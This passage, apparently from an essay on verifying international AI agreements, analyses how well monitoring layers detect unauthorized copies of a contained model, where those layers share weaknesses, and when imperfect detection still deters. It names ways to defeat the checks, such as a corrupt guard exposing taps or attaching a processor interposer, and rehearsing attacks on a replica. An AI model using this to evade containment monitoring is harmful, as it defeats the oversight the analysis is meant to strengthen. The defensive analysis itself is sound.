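Suppose there is a prior probability p = 20% that someone copied the system by a given route, and that monitoring would detect such a copy with probability d. If monitoring detects nothing, the probability of a copy falls to 2.4% if d = 90%, and to 11% if d = 50%. If nobody monitored the route, d = 0 and the probability stays at 20%, no matter how much time passes without a detection.

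The operator should have to supply the evidence, since only they can explain the traffic and open the machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. In Cankaya's design, an operator who cannot produce the traffic behind a hash fails the check outright. If a rerun gives a different result, an investigation follows instead, because the cause may be a technical fault.

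This burden needs a limit, because even an honest operator can't prove that no copy exists. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. An agreement should list in advance what the operator must account for, such as all traffic since a certain date and every drive that left the building. An operator who has accounted for everything on that list has met the obligation, even though some doubt about copies remains.

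### Whether the layers fail independently

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six "largely independent" layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The case for combining them is easy to see in numbers. If each layer has a 50% chance of catching a violation and they fail independently, together they catch

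1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98%.

But if there is a 20% chance that a single event disables all six, the total can't exceed 80%, however good each layer is. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or have not undergone serious attacks, so there are no records of failures from which to measure how often they would fail together. Their designs do show several shared weaknesses:

- The taps and power meters are in the same building. A corrupt guard could expose both, and could also let someone attach an interposer to a processor whose security features form another layer.
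- The power bound falls from 1.16 to 0.34 only if the verifier can rerun the declared work. Checking the taps' records also requires reruns, so a fault in the cluster that performs them would weaken both layers.
- Whistleblowing and interviews depend on the same employees. If only three loyal people know about a copy, both may fail.

National intelligence is the most independent layer, since it needs neither the operator's cooperation nor the devices on site. Calling the technical layers "largely independent" seems too optimistic. Cankaya tries to reduce shared failures by using equipment from different suppliers, but warns that this works only if the devices do not share vulnerabilities. He also notes that an attacker can practise on a replica and attempt only what has worked reliably. An attack rehearsed this way is likely to defeat several layers at once.

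Fewer of the six layers apply to a single confined model than to the activities they are meant for, which use thousands of chips for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that only chip features and network taps might also verify that a model stays contained. A small deployment's power use could fall within a power meter's margin of error, and it needs too few people for the staff-based layers to be robust. If two independent layers each have a 50% chance of detection, the combined chance is 75%, and the operator will choose the route with the lowest chance.

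Imperfect detection can still deter. Cankaya uses the rule that cheating does not pay if the chance of detection d times the cost of being caught L exceeds the expected gain G:

dL > G.

With d = 25%, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain to deter a violation. Such a penalty is plausible for a company that could lose its license, but less so for a government that expects a decisive military advantage. Deterrence also works better against continuing violations than against theft, because an operator who breaks a rule every day risks detection every day and has to stop when caught. Copying a model carries that risk only once, and the operator can keep the copy even after being penalized.
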